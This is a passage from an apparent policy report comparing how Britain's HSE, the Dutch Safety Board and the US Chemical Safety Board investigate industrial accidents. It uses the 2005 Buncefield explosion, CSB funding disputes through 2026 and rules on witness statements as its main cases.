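Much of the official response came before the board's report. Soon after the fire, the government ordered a review of safety at high-risk companies, and the municipality, inspectorates and industry began drawing up measures. The security minister answered the board's main recommendations the day after it published its findings, in *Brief van de minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie, 2012), which also describes improvements from the previous year.

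The regional safety authority promised to adopt the board's recommendations (Veiligheidsregio Midden- en West-Brabant, *Aanbevelingen rapport Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid worden overgenomen*, 2012). A year later, members of parliament were still questioning the minister about the government's response (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2013).

It is hard to tell how much of this the board caused, because the fire had already put the government under pressure and the inspectorates had already reported many of the same failures. Municipalities were also increasingly handing supervision to regional services with more expertise before the report came out. Since 2016 the provinces have been responsible for all major-hazard sites, so a municipality would no longer decide on the permit of a company like Chemie-Pack.

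## How does Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigate plants it regulates?

By the time a British chemical plant has an accident, HSE may have inspected it several times and read its safety plans. HSE then investigates the accident and, in England and Wales, decides whether to prosecute the company. Britain has a separate investigator for railway accidents but none for chemical plants.

At major-hazard sites, HSE and the Environment Agency do this work together as the COMAH Competent Authority. Companies that run the most dangerous sites, known as top-tier sites, must send the authority a safety report in which they identify possible major accidents and show that they have taken the necessary measures against them. Inspectors plan their visits using this report and what they found on earlier visits. The authority must shut down a site if its precautions are seriously deficient. The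 Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which supervised the investigation of a 2005 oil depot explosion, described these duties in its initial report of July 2006.

The authority therefore already has files at the start of an investigation that an outside board would have to request. But those files may show what its own inspectors overlooked.

### From the accident to the courtroom

If the imagined solvent tank were at a top-tier site in England, the authority would have to investigate a major accident there. The COMAH Regulations require it to collect enough information for a full analysis of any major accident, including how the company was organized and managed. HSE has more choice about whether to investigate smaller accidents. It considers how much harm the accident caused or could have caused, the company's record, and whether the accident matters to other companies.

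Because two workers died, the police would lead the investigation until they or the prosecutors had ruled out unlawful killing, with HSE's inspectors working alongside them. The police may also lead at first even when nobody has died. At the Buncefield oil depot, HSE took over from Hertfordshire police three days after the explosion.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets inspectors enter the site, take photographs and samples, copy records and order the company to leave the wreckage undisturbed. They can also require witnesses to answer questions. A court cannot use those answers against the witness, but it can use them against the company. Statements to the Dutch Safety Board have broader protection.

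Inspectors can act before the investigation ends if the site is still dangerous. They can issue an improvement notice, which gives a company time to fix a problem, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity. Once the fire at Buncefield was out, HSE prohibited two operators from working on their parts of the depot until they had agreed risk assessments with HSE.

A lawyer who took no part in the investigation decides whether to prosecute. According to the Buncefield board's initial report, the lawyer asks whether a court is more likely than not to convict and, if so, whether a prosecution would be in the public interest. Reasons to prosecute include a death caused by the offence, reckless disregard for safety and persistent poor compliance. The lawyer also checks that the investigators have identified any evidence that might help the defence.

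HSE does not publish a full report on every accident it investigates, so the public often learns the causes from a trial. The 1974 act also allows for a special report on an exceptional accident. In 2005 the power to order one belonged to the Health and Safety Commission, a body above HSE that has since merged with it. The commission used this power after the explosion at Buncefield.

### How Tank 912 overflowed

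Buncefield, in Hemel Hempstead, was the fifth-largest fuel distribution depot in Britain. Three companies operated top-tier sites there. One was Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron. It had a board of directors but no employees, and Total's staff ran its site.

On the evening of Saturday, December 10, 2005, petrol began flowing through a pipeline into HOSL's Tank 912. According to *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's 2011 account of the causes, the tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning, so the control room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms all depended on its reading, and none went off.

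A separate switch near the top of the tank should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the pipeline. A padlock was supposed to hold the switch's test lever horizontal, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped. The contractor that installed the switch, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained what the padlock was for.

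By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. It broke into droplets as it fell, which helped it evaporate into a white cloud of vapour that spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by saw the cloud and alerted staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then.

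The fire burned for five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. The explosion injured 43 people, none seriously, and killed nobody, mainly because it happened early on a Sunday. About 16,500 people worked on the neighbouring industrial estate. Fuel and firefighting foam leaked into the groundwater. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the cost at more than £1 billion, the highest of any industrial accident in Britain.

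### Why nobody had fixed the gauge

The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in Motherwell, but nobody established why it kept sticking. The supervisors did not record the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck.

The supervisors had also come to rely on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. The written procedures did not explain how to choose a tank or whether it was ever acceptable to fill one past its alarm level, and each of the eight supervisors worked differently. The supervisors could not control two of the three pipelines into the depot or see how fast fuel was coming through them. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into Tank 912 rose from 550 to about 900 cubic metres an hour without their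 knowledge.

The workload made this worse. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, partly because HOSL had taken over the business of a neighbouring Shell terminal in 2002. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for seven days in a row. They resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay, and HOSL's directors were slow to approve one. Shortly before the explosion, the operations manager offered to resign because of the pressure.

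Managers paid more attention to personal safety than to preventing major accidents, as managers had at BP's Texas City refinery nine months earlier. Auditors had checked that HOSL had a safety management system, but not whether anyone used it.

### The regulators' part in the story

HOSL's safety report was also misleading. According to the report, the walls built to contain spills around the tanks met industry codes, but several had joints that were neither watertight nor fire-resistant. A contractor had written the report, and HOSL's directors never scrutinized it.

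In its 2011 account, the authority blames the company for this. But the company had sent the safety report to the authority, which had a duty to examine it. *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), a set of workshop notes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, suggests that HSE had still not finished assessing the report two or more years after receiving it. The participants wondered whether HSE had too few staff, set very high standards for approval or gave the work low priority. Several entries have question marks beside them, so the notes are weak evidence of a failure, but they do show what an investigator needed to find out.

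HSE had also advised local planners on what could safely stand near the depot. For this advice, it assumed that the worst credible accident was a burning pool of fuel. It had considered a vapour explosion where tankers were loading, but not one from an overflowing tank. The explosion destroyed the premises of 20 businesses.

HSE had a reasonable defence on this point, because the explosion surprised specialists too. Standard methods predicted pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the open car parks beside the depot, but investigators estimated the actual pressures reached 700 to 1,000 millibars. But HSE was not the right body to decide whether its own mistake was excusable.

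On December 20, 2005, the Health and Safety Commission directed HSE and the Environment Agency to investigate the explosion jointly, and gave the investigation eight terms of reference. Most were routine, such as establishing the root causes, passing on urgent safety information and recommending improvements. But the third was to examine how the two agencies had themselves regulated the depot. To answer the objection that they would be judging their own work, the commission set up a supervisory board with an independent chair, the first for a British investigation of this kind.

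### Lord Newton's board

The chair was Lord Newton of Braintree, a former Conservative cabinet minister. The other members included Dougal Drysdale, a leading fire scientist, and Peter Baxter, a Cambridge physician who specialized in environmental medicine.

Regulators also sat on the board. Paul Leinster was director of operations at the Environment Agency, and Taf Powell directed HSE's offshore division. Powell also managed the investigation that the board supervised. Newton recalls in *The Anatomy of the Buncefield Independent Major Incident Investigation* that he became chair on January 12, 2006. Powell's team had started work at the depot almost four weeks earlier.

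Staff from the two regulators, not the board, collected the evidence, with help from HSE's own laboratory, and Powell reported their findings to the board. The regulators also kept the decision on whether to prosecute. The board addressed its reports to the regulators, which were two of the bodies whose conduct it had to examine.

Within these limits the board worked fairly openly. It published nine reports in just under three years, as well as a website for residents and businesses. *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, 2008) collects the reports. The first appeared ten weeks after the explosion. In it, Powell confirmed that a cloud of vapour had exploded but declined to speculate about how the fuel had escaped, partly because a wrong theory could have led other depots to fix the wrong thing.

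The board also pressed the regulators. In May 2006 it called on HSE to urgently review its advice to planners. Two months later it told the commission and the authority to make sure that the law and their resources were sufficient to get better equipment installed at every depot that needed it. The board wanted the government to give very high priority to closing any gap they found in the law.

The board had made 78 recommendations by the time it closed on December 11, 2008, exactly three years after the explosion, according to the law firm CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*. They covered the design and operation of fuel depots, emergency planning, research into the explosion, and building near dangerous sites. Thirty-two concerned emergencies, from preparing for them to helping a town recover afterwards. In *The Buncefield Investigation*, a joint response from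 November 2008, the UK Government and the regulators reported good progress on the recommendations.

### What changed before the trial

The authority acted before the recommendations came. On February 21, 2006, the day of the first progress report, it sent a safety alert to about 1,100 operators of dangerous sites and asked fuel depots to review how they detected and dealt with escaping fuel. Its inspectors then visited all 108 British fuel depots large enough to fall under the COMAH Regulations. Investigators found the weakness in the switch's design within months, issued two improvement notices to its suppliers in June, and warned other users in July. TAV later added a pin to stop the lever from dropping.

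A separate investigator could have published the same warnings, but it could not have sent inspectors to 108 depots and given them the power to order repairs. After Texas City, the CSB had no power to order repairs at BP's other refineries.

Regulators and companies wrote the new standards for fuel depots together, through the Buncefield Standards Task Group they set up in June 2006. When the group finished its work in July 2007, HSE said it had worked in parallel with Newton's board but independently of it. A longer-lasting body, the Process Safety Leadership Group, then took over. A director of the refining company Ineos chaired the new group, which also included the trade unions and took on carrying out the board's recommendations.

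The Process Safety Leadership Group's final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, came out in 2009 and covered automatic shutdown, protection against overfilling and the walls around tanks. The industry agreed to upgrade every British site that stored large amounts of petrol, and the authority monitored the work through its normal inspections. The group believed that involving companies and unions made its guidance more practical. That is plausible, since companies know what they can install and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. But involving companies also gave them a chance to resist expensive rules, and the regulator was negotiating with companies it might later have to prosecute.

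In HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025), HSE board member Ken Rivers credits the disaster with a "more mature and collaborative relationship" between industry and regulator. This is the regulator's own assessment. A better test would be whether tanks now overflow less often, but HSE gives no figures on that.

### Five convictions and a late explanation

The criminal case ended at St Albans Crown Court on July 16, 2010. Total and the British Pipeline Agency, which ran a neighbouring site, pleaded guilty to all the charges against them. HOSL admitted causing pollution, and the court convicted it of failing to take the measures necessary to prevent a major accident. The court also convicted Motherwell and TAV of safety offences. The judge blamed the failings more on slackness, inefficiency and complacency than on cost-cutting.

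HSE's *Response to the Buncefield incident* puts total fines and costs at almost £10 million. The authority's 2011 account lists £2 million in fines for Total's two safety offences, but this is probably a mistake. *Undisclosed Buncefield report should be made public, says lawyer* (2011), in the safety magazine SHP, gives £3 million for the same offences, which brings the total to about £9.4 million. Motherwell and TAV, whose mistakes had left the switch useless, were each fined £1,000.

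The authority published the underlying causes only after the trial. The head of its management group told industry and union representatives that the board had based many of its recommendations on information it could not disclose during the criminal case (MacDonald, 2011, *Competent Authority publishes Buncefield*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 11, 2005 | Tank 912 overflows and the vapour explodes |
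| December 20, 2005 | The commission orders a joint investigation and a special report |
| January 12, 2006 | Lord Newton becomes chair of the board |
| February 21, 2006 | The board publishes its first progress report; the authority sends out a safety alert |
| May 9, 2006 | The third progress report identifies Tank 912 as the source of the fuel |
| July 13, 2006 | The board issues its initial report |
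| March 29, 2007 | The board makes recommendations on the design and operation of depots |
| July 15, 2008 | The board makes its last recommendations, on building near dangerous sites |
| December 11, 2008 | The board publishes its final report and closes |
| July 16, 2010 | The court sentences the five companies |
| February 16, 2011 | The authority publishes the underlying causes |

The full explanation took 62 months. The prosecutions clearly account for the 19 months between the board's final report and the sentences, since the board already knew enough about the underlying causes to base recommendations on them.

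It is harder to say how much the prosecutions slowed the work in the three years before that. The site was badly damaged, and investigators could not reach the area around Tank 912 until February 2006. But the same team was also gathering evidence for a trial, which requires more certainty than a safety recommendation. The CSB took only two years to investigate Texas City, where OSHA handled the penalties separately.

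The prosecutions do not explain the last seven months. The authority's account is a 36-page summary, and much of the evidence behind it had already come out in court.

A separate investigator might still have faced some of the delay, since English law restricts publications that could prejudice a jury. But a criminal case does not always delay a safety report for years, as the Dutch Safety Board reported on the Chemie-Pack fire within thirteen months despite a criminal case.

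The delay probably did little to slow the spread of the technical lessons. Depots knew about the switch by July 2006, and HSE's chair, Judith Hackitt, credited the interim reports with allowing early action, according to SHP. Other companies learned much later about the 14 gauge failures, the unused defect log and the directors who had not scrutinized their own safety report. These details could have helped a manager recognize the same habits at another plant. The authority wrote in 2011 that its account contained no new lessons about preventing major accidents, but it urged every major-hazard industry to read the account.

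### Did the independent chair solve the problem?

Newton's board probably made the account of the explosion more trustworthy, because it included outside scientists, published its findings early, and openly challenged HSE's planning advice. Roy Tozer, a lawyer who had represented Total throughout the investigation, criticized the regulators' secrecy at a conference in May 2011. But in SHP's report of his talk, he does not dispute how the tank overflowed, and Total had pleaded guilty.

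The board was much less successful on the regulators' own role. In July 2006 it promised to include the full findings of its review of HSE and the Environment Agency in its final report. It completed the 77-page review, which made 38 recommendations, but did not publish it with the final report in December 2008.

There was good reason to hold it back at that point, because the companies could have used criticism of the inspectors in their defence, and publishing it before the trial might have influenced a jury. That reason no longer applied after July 2010, but the authority's account of February 2011 covers the companies' failures and does not assess how it had regulated them. MacDonald wrote in the foreword that the authority had improved its approach to regulation, but did not explain what had been wrong with the old one.

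When Tozer spoke three months later, the review was still secret, although defence lawyers had received it for the trial and some of its recommendations had been read out in court. Tozer had asked whether he could publicize the rest, and was told that the review was an internal document and that the law on criminal evidence restricted its use. That law limits what defendants may do with papers they receive from the prosecution, but it does not prevent a regulator from publishing a review of its own work.

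Tozer was not neutral, since his client had just paid millions of pounds for the disaster and might have welcomed some blame falling on the inspectors. He said he was not speaking for Total or excusing what it had done. Whatever his motives, the board had promised to publish the review's findings and had not.

The independent chair could not correct this, because the board had closed in 2008 and left the review with the regulators it concerned. The regulators may have acted on the 38 recommendations in private, but outsiders could not check. HSE's page on Buncefield now lists a report by the board on HSE's policies and procedures among the documents available from the National Archives. This is presumably the same review, so it seems to have become public, but more than five years after the explosion.

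## How free is each investigator from regulators, ministers and prosecutors?

The review of how HSE had regulated Buncefield stayed private for years because the regulators under review could decide whether to publish it. The CSB and the Dutch Safety Board also control their own reports, but neither regulates chemical plants, so they have less reason to protect an inspectorate. The CSB criticized OSHA after Texas City, and the Dutch board criticized several inspectorates after the Chemie-Pack fire.

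A separate board still depends on the government, though. Politicians choose its members and pay for its work, and prosecutors may want its evidence.

### Who appoints the leaders and who can dismiss them

The president appoints the CSB's five members, and chooses its chairperson, with the Senate's consent (*40 C.F.R. § 1600.2*, 2026). The law lets the president remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress wrote similar clauses for other independent agencies to stop presidents from dismissing people merely for disagreeing with them.

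In March 2015, fourteen members of a House committee, from both parties, asked President Obama to use this power against the CSB's chairperson, Rafael Moure-Eraso. Their letter, which the House Oversight Committee (2015) released, accused him of malfeasance. Scientific American reported on a survey in which 80 percent of the board's employees felt "much frustration" with its top leadership and 47 percent thought senior leaders discouraged dissent. Moure-Eraso resigned soon afterwards. Independent boards can be badly run, so somebody has to be able to remove their leaders.

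The limits on removal may no longer bind the president. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which works on competition and consumer protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The commission's removal clause, quoted in the ABA Journal, is worded the same as the CSB's. The case did not concern the CSB, and a court might treat a board that cannot fine or prosecute anyone differently. But a CSB member dismissed by the president would now have a much weaker legal case for staying.

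So far the president has weakened the board without dismissing anyone. He has chosen not to fill three of its five seats, according to Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*. The two remaining members' terms end in February 2027 (Safety+Health, *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*). The board expects to finish its Longview report that spring. Unless the president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, the board may have no members left to approve the report.

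The government appoints the Dutch Safety Board's members by royal decree. Some have come from politics, such as Jeroen Dijsselbloem, a former finance minister who chaired the board from 2019 to 2022. A former minister understands how ministries work but may know people whose decisions the board is examining. The board can deal with this by having a member sit out a case, as Erwin Muller did after the Chemie-Pack fire.

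Dutch ministers can ask the board for an investigation but cannot insist on one. They do have some control over what the board sees. The Public Prosecution Service explained in 2008 that the interior and defence ministers may refuse to cooperate on security grounds, and that the justice minister may refuse to protect a criminal investigation. This could matter a great deal if the board were investigating a military or intelligence system, though it would matter little after a fire at a private factory.

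In Britain, the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions appoints HSE's board, including its chair. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, the minister may direct HSE's general work but may not tell it how to enforce the law in a particular case. HSE is therefore fairly well protected from a minister who wants to spare a company. The act has no similar safeguard against HSE acting in its own interests, because it lets HSE decide when to publish a special report and whether to publish all or only part of it.

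| | Chemical Safety Board | Dutch Safety Board | Health and Safety Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | The president, with the Senate's consent | The government, by royal decree | The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions |
| Who sets its budget | Congress, after a request from the president | Parliament, through the justice ministry's budget | Parliament, through the work and pensions department, with added income from fees |
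| Who chooses the cases | The chairperson, after consulting the other members | The board, apart from compulsory cases | HSE, apart from compulsory cases |
| Who can hold back a report | The board | The board | HSE |

### The proposals to close the Chemical Safety Board

The CSB is legally independent, but Congress has to renew its budget every year. President Trump has proposed six times to close the board, most recently in his fiscal 2027 budget. His administration told Sherwood that the board was "an unconstitutional independent agency" and that it duplicated the powers of the EPA and OSHA.

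The administration had given a fuller explanation the year before, in a budget document that the CSB itself published. In it, the administration complained that the board recommends "policies that they have no authority to create or enforce", according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). The administration concluded that this work belongs in agencies that can issue regulations.

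The administration's argument is almost the reverse of the Senate committee's case for separating investigators from rule-makers. It has a point about the board's limited influence, since there is one Texas City recommendation that OSHA has still not adopted. But moving the investigators into OSHA would not have made OSHA more likely to adopt that recommendation, and might have prevented the investigators from making it.

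The charge of duplication is also weak. John Bresland, a former chair of the CSB, argued that no other agency is designed to learn the deeper lessons of an accident and publish them for everyone (Dake 2026, *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding*). Bresland is naturally attached to a board he once led, but the chemical industry, which has more reason to resent an investigator, has also called the board's reports a valuable resource (Chemistry World, *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*).

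Closing the board would save very little money, because it had fewer than 50 employees in mid-2025. It had investigated nearly 180 accidents between 1998 and then. Its chairperson, Steve Owens, argued that it would pay for itself by preventing even one catastrophe. He is surely right about a disaster as expensive as Buncefield, but it is very hard to prove that a particular recommendation prevented one.

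Congress has never agreed to close the board. For fiscal 2026, the House proposed cutting the board's budget to $8.2 million and the Senate proposed $14.4 million. The two chambers settled on $14 million in a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Trump signed it on January 23, 2026.

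One condition of the money, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), is that the EPA's inspector general must also serve as the CSB's. The board's auditor therefore comes from an agency that the board may have to criticize. This is a fairly small concern, because inspectors general are supposed to work independently of their agencies, but Congress could have avoided it by giving the board its own auditor.

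Four months after Trump signed the bill, the tank at Longview burst and killed 11 workers. The CSB announced that its investigators would arrive the next day. The investigation could easily take more than a year, but the agency had guaranteed funding only until the end of September.

At the time, the House was considering a draft bill that would cut the board's funding by $6 million, to $8 million, for fiscal 2027, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview, proposed restoring the full $14 million. The committee adopted her amendment on June 3, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). Dake reports that the amendment had support from both parties.

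The board was lucky that Gluesenkamp Perez sat on the committee that writes the budget, and that the committee was discussing it eight days after the accident. Congress had rejected all the earlier requests to close the board, so it would probably have survived anyway, but perhaps with much less money.

As of December 5, 2026, the board still has no full-year budget for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1. The House committee's bill would give the board $14 million, while the president's request includes no money for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on November 12.

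In the meantime, a stopgap law funds federal agencies until December 11, generally at 2026 levels. Congress will most likely pass another stopgap lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that would let the Senate combine a stopgap with the annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). If Congress does not extend funding in time, the CSB will probably have to suspend much of its work, including the Longview investigation. Even with another stopgap, it will not know its budget for the rest of the year.

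The European bodies also depend on annual budgets. The Dutch Safety Board receives its money through the Ministry of Justice and Security, which it sometimes has to investigate. The British government's grant to HSE fell by roughly half during the 2010s. HSE partly makes up for this by charging companies for some of its work, including supervising major-hazard sites.

But a government would find it much harder to close HSE than the CSB, because without HSE nobody would inspect most British factories or enforce the law in them. If the CSB closed, American chemical plants could keep operating, and people might not notice the loss until the next disaster. A regulator that investigates accidents is less independent than a separate investigator, but its other duties make it more likely to survive. HSE managers who are short of inspectors can still investigate fewer accidents, which would be less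 noticeable than a closure.

### Why Britain took rail investigations away from the regulator

Britain separated rail accident investigation from regulation after a crash that called the regulator's own work into question. On October 5, 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an incoming express almost head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

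The government appointed Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. The railway inspectorate, then part of HSE, was responsible for approving new signalling and checking that railway companies controlled their risks. In *The Ladbroke Grove Rail Inquiry* (2001), Cullen strongly criticized Railtrack, the company that owned the tracks and signals, for failing to deal with the earlier errors. He also found that the inspectorate had trusted Railtrack too much and had not pressed it hard enough.

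Cullen recommended a new, independent body to investigate rail accidents. He was concerned that HSE could end up investigating its own decisions. Even if it did this fairly, the public might not believe the result. He also wanted the search for causes to be separate from any prosecution, as it already was in aviation and shipping.

Parliament created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in 2003, and the branch began work in October 2005. It does not regulate railways, prosecute anyone or assign blame. But it is part of the Department for Transport, and its chief inspector reports to the transport secretary. Cullen's reform made rail investigators independent of the regulator, but they are less independent of ministers.

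The Buncefield explosion happened less than two months after the branch opened, yet Britain did not create a similar body for chemicals. One likely reason is that governments tend to reform the industry in which people have just died. Cullen's inquiry was about railways, and Buncefield killed nobody, so there were no bereaved families to campaign for a new investigator. Giving the Buncefield investigation an independent chair also answered some of the criticism without a new law.

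European law encouraged different arrangements for rail and chemical accidents. A 2004 directive required each member state to have a rail investigator independent of the railway companies and the safety regulator. The directive on major chemical accidents required the competent authority to collect the information needed for a full analysis. Britain could therefore leave this work with HSE, though countries could also have a separate board, as the Netherlands did.

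HSE also had a better reputation for independence in some industries than on the railways, where it had a conflict of interest at Ladbroke Grove. In 1990 Cullen reported on the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The Department of Energy was then responsible for both promoting oil production and regulating its safety. Cullen recommended moving safety regulation to HSE, which resolved that conflict of interest.

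These reasons help to explain the difference but do not really justify it, because an inspector who has assessed a fuel depot's safety report is in much the same position as one who has approved a signal. The best argument for treating chemicals differently is that major chemical accidents are rare in Britain, so a board that investigated nothing else might struggle to keep its specialists busy.

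### The dispute over Turkish Airlines flight 1951

An investigator that is separate from the regulator can still come under pressure from a powerful company or another country's government. The Dutch Safety Board was accused of yielding to such pressure when it investigated an air crash.

On February 25, 2009, a Boeing 737 from Istanbul crashed in a field just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. One of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, had wrongly indicated that the plane was about to land. The automatic throttle therefore reduced the engines to idle while the plane was still in the air. The pilots did not notice in time how much speed they had lost.

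The board published its report in 2010. In 2020, after two crashes of the newer Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Chris Hamby re-examined the case for the *New York Times* in *How Boeing's Responsibility in a Deadly Crash "Got Buried"*. He reported that the board had left out or played down criticisms of Boeing after objections from an American team that included Boeing and federal safety officials. The board had also not published a study it commissioned from Sidney Dekker, an expert on human error, which was much more critical of Boeing's design than the final report was.

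The Americans were entitled to comment because, under international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft was designed and built takes part in the investigation. The manufacturer may advise that country's team. The investigator must either change the draft in response to the country's comments or, if the country wishes, attach them to the report.

The board replied that it was common to adjust a draft after comments, and that it had used the parts of Dekker's study it considered relevant. It then published the study. The 2010 report had not cleared Boeing. It described how the faulty altimeter had affected the throttle, and recommended that Boeing make the altimeter system more reliable.

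Hamby's evidence shows that the Americans asked for changes and got some of them, but not that the board acted improperly in making them, because a comment from Boeing could be both self-interested and correct. The stronger criticism is that the board kept Dekker's study private for a decade, so readers of the report could not tell how far the board had departed from its own expert's advice.

The dispute also shows a gap in the Dutch rules on comments. The board has to explain its decision only when it rejects a comment, so it could accept one that changes its conclusions without saying why.

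### Can a court use what people tell an investigator?

Suppose, after the imagined solvent explosion, the overworked supervisor admits to investigators that he signed the air test form without doing the test. Whether prosecutors could use this admission depends on the country and on who asked the questions.

Dutch law gives the most protection to people who give statements to investigators. Under Article 69 of the act that governs the Dutch Safety Board, nobody may use a person's statement as evidence in a criminal, disciplinary or civil case unless that person expressly agrees. Prosecutors may not seize the record of the statement or call the investigator as a witness. The article also covers medical information, opinions from the board's analysis, and the documents the board writes.

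Article 70 goes further and generally forbids the board's staff to report offences they discover. The exceptions are certain serious crimes, lying under oath to the board and obstructing its investigators. Another exception lets prosecutors use recordings from cockpits and other vehicles in cases such as murder, manslaughter and terrorism.

The protection does not make the supervisor immune. Prosecutors can still question him themselves, although he may refuse to answer. They can also find the form at the plant and ask his colleagues whether they saw him do the test. The Dutch Safety Board's *Frequently asked questions* describes the protection more broadly, as covering all the information the board gathers and the results of technical examinations. Article 69 does not list physical evidence such as the tank, so a witness should probably rely on the article rather than the board's summary.

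The board and the prosecutors therefore need to share the wreckage without sharing the interviews. They agreed on a protocol for this in 2005, which the Public Prosecution Service attached to its 2008 instruction. When both investigate the same accident, they must meet immediately and put their plans in writing. If both want the same object, the prosecutors seize it and let the board examine it. Neither may run a test that would destroy evidence, such as cutting up a corroded piece of steel, until the other agrees.

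The board usually telephones the prosecutors to ask whether they are investigating. The protocol lets it skip the call at first, because companies might become less willing to report accidents to the board if a call appeared to have prompted a criminal case.

American law keeps the CSB's conclusions out of suits for damages but not out of criminal trials, and it does not mention witnesses' statements. The supervisor could refuse to incriminate himself, as anyone in the United States can, but if he talked he would have less protection than in the Netherlands.

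The American rule also leaves victims with plenty of evidence. The family of the two brothers who died at Longview cannot use the CSB's opinion of the mill's decisions in their lawsuit, but they can ask the court to make the mill hand over its inspection reports, which the board's interim update has already described. A published safety report can show victims where to look for evidence, even if a jury never sees the report.

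In Britain, the supervisor would have to answer questions from inspectors gathering evidence for a possible trial. A court could use his answers only against his employer, but he might reasonably worry about his job, and a company lawyer might advise managers to say as little as the law allows. British rail and air investigators offer witnesses more protection, because outsiders generally need a court order to obtain their statements.

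The High Court applied this protection after a vintage jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham in 2015, killing 11 men. The police asked for the pilot's statements to the air accident investigators. In *Chief Constable of Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport* (2016), the court refused, partly because disclosure would discourage people from speaking to investigators in future. But it let the police have film from cameras in the cockpit. A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019.

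### Candour against accountability

The case for protecting statements is that people are more likely to explain what they did if they will not lose their freedom or their job for doing so. Investigators can establish the immediate cause of an explosion from metal, instruments and records, but underlying causes often depend on what people knew and why they acted as they did. At Buncefield, for example, investigators could not have learned from the tank and its gauge why supervisors left the gauge's failures out of the defect log.

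It is uncertain how much difference legal protection for witnesses makes. The CSB learned a good deal about Texas City without a ban like the Dutch one on using statements as evidence, and HSE learned a good deal about Buncefield while preparing a prosecution. Many witnesses are not at risk of punishment and want to help. Protection probably matters most for the few people who made the important decisions, and an investigator cannot easily tell what they have left out.

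The first argument for accountability is that the relatives of the workers who died at Longview may want to know who kept the tank in use, and a safety report that names nobody will not satisfy them. Punishment can also prevent accidents, because a manager who expects to answer for a postponed repair has more reason to do it. And if a company's managers could shield damaging facts by telling the investigator first, the protection would harm the public it is meant to help.

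The Dutch arrangement deals with that last danger by protecting the witness's statement but not the underlying facts. Prosecutors can still build their own case, as they did after Chemie-Pack. Washington State has shown that the same division can work under American law by fining the Longview mill while the CSB continues its investigation. Running two investigations costs more, and some witnesses must be interviewed twice. But the investigator can publish without waiting for a verdict, as HSE and the Environment Agency had to do after Buncefield.

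Separate investigations cannot satisfy both aims in every case. If the supervisor's admission to the Dutch board were the only evidence that he had skipped the air test, he could escape punishment. The board could still explain why he skipped it, and the plant's owner could make sure the next supervisor did not have three jobs to do at once.

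## Can one board cover every sector and still know enough?

An honest answer helps investigators only if they understand it. After the imagined solvent explosion, the supervisor might admit that he skipped the air test. Someone would still have to work out whether the test would have detected vapour leaking a few metres from the welder. An engineer who had worked with storage tanks for years could probably answer that quickly, but an investigator who spent last month on a ferry collision would need help.

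### Staff, money and output

The Dutch Safety Board has twice as many employees as the CSB, but it covers far more than chemical plants. HSE is much larger than either. The American figures below come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), and the Dutch ones come from the Dutch Safety Board. The British staff and spending figures come from the *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025), and HSE (2026) gives provisional figures for the following year's output.

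| | Chemical Safety Board | Dutch Safety Board | Health and Safety Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 42 (September 2025) | 84, or about 78 full-time equivalents (2025) | 2,986 full-time equivalents (2024–25) |
| Money | $14.4 million budget (fiscal 2025) | €17.3 million government contribution (2025) | £310 million spending (2024–25) |
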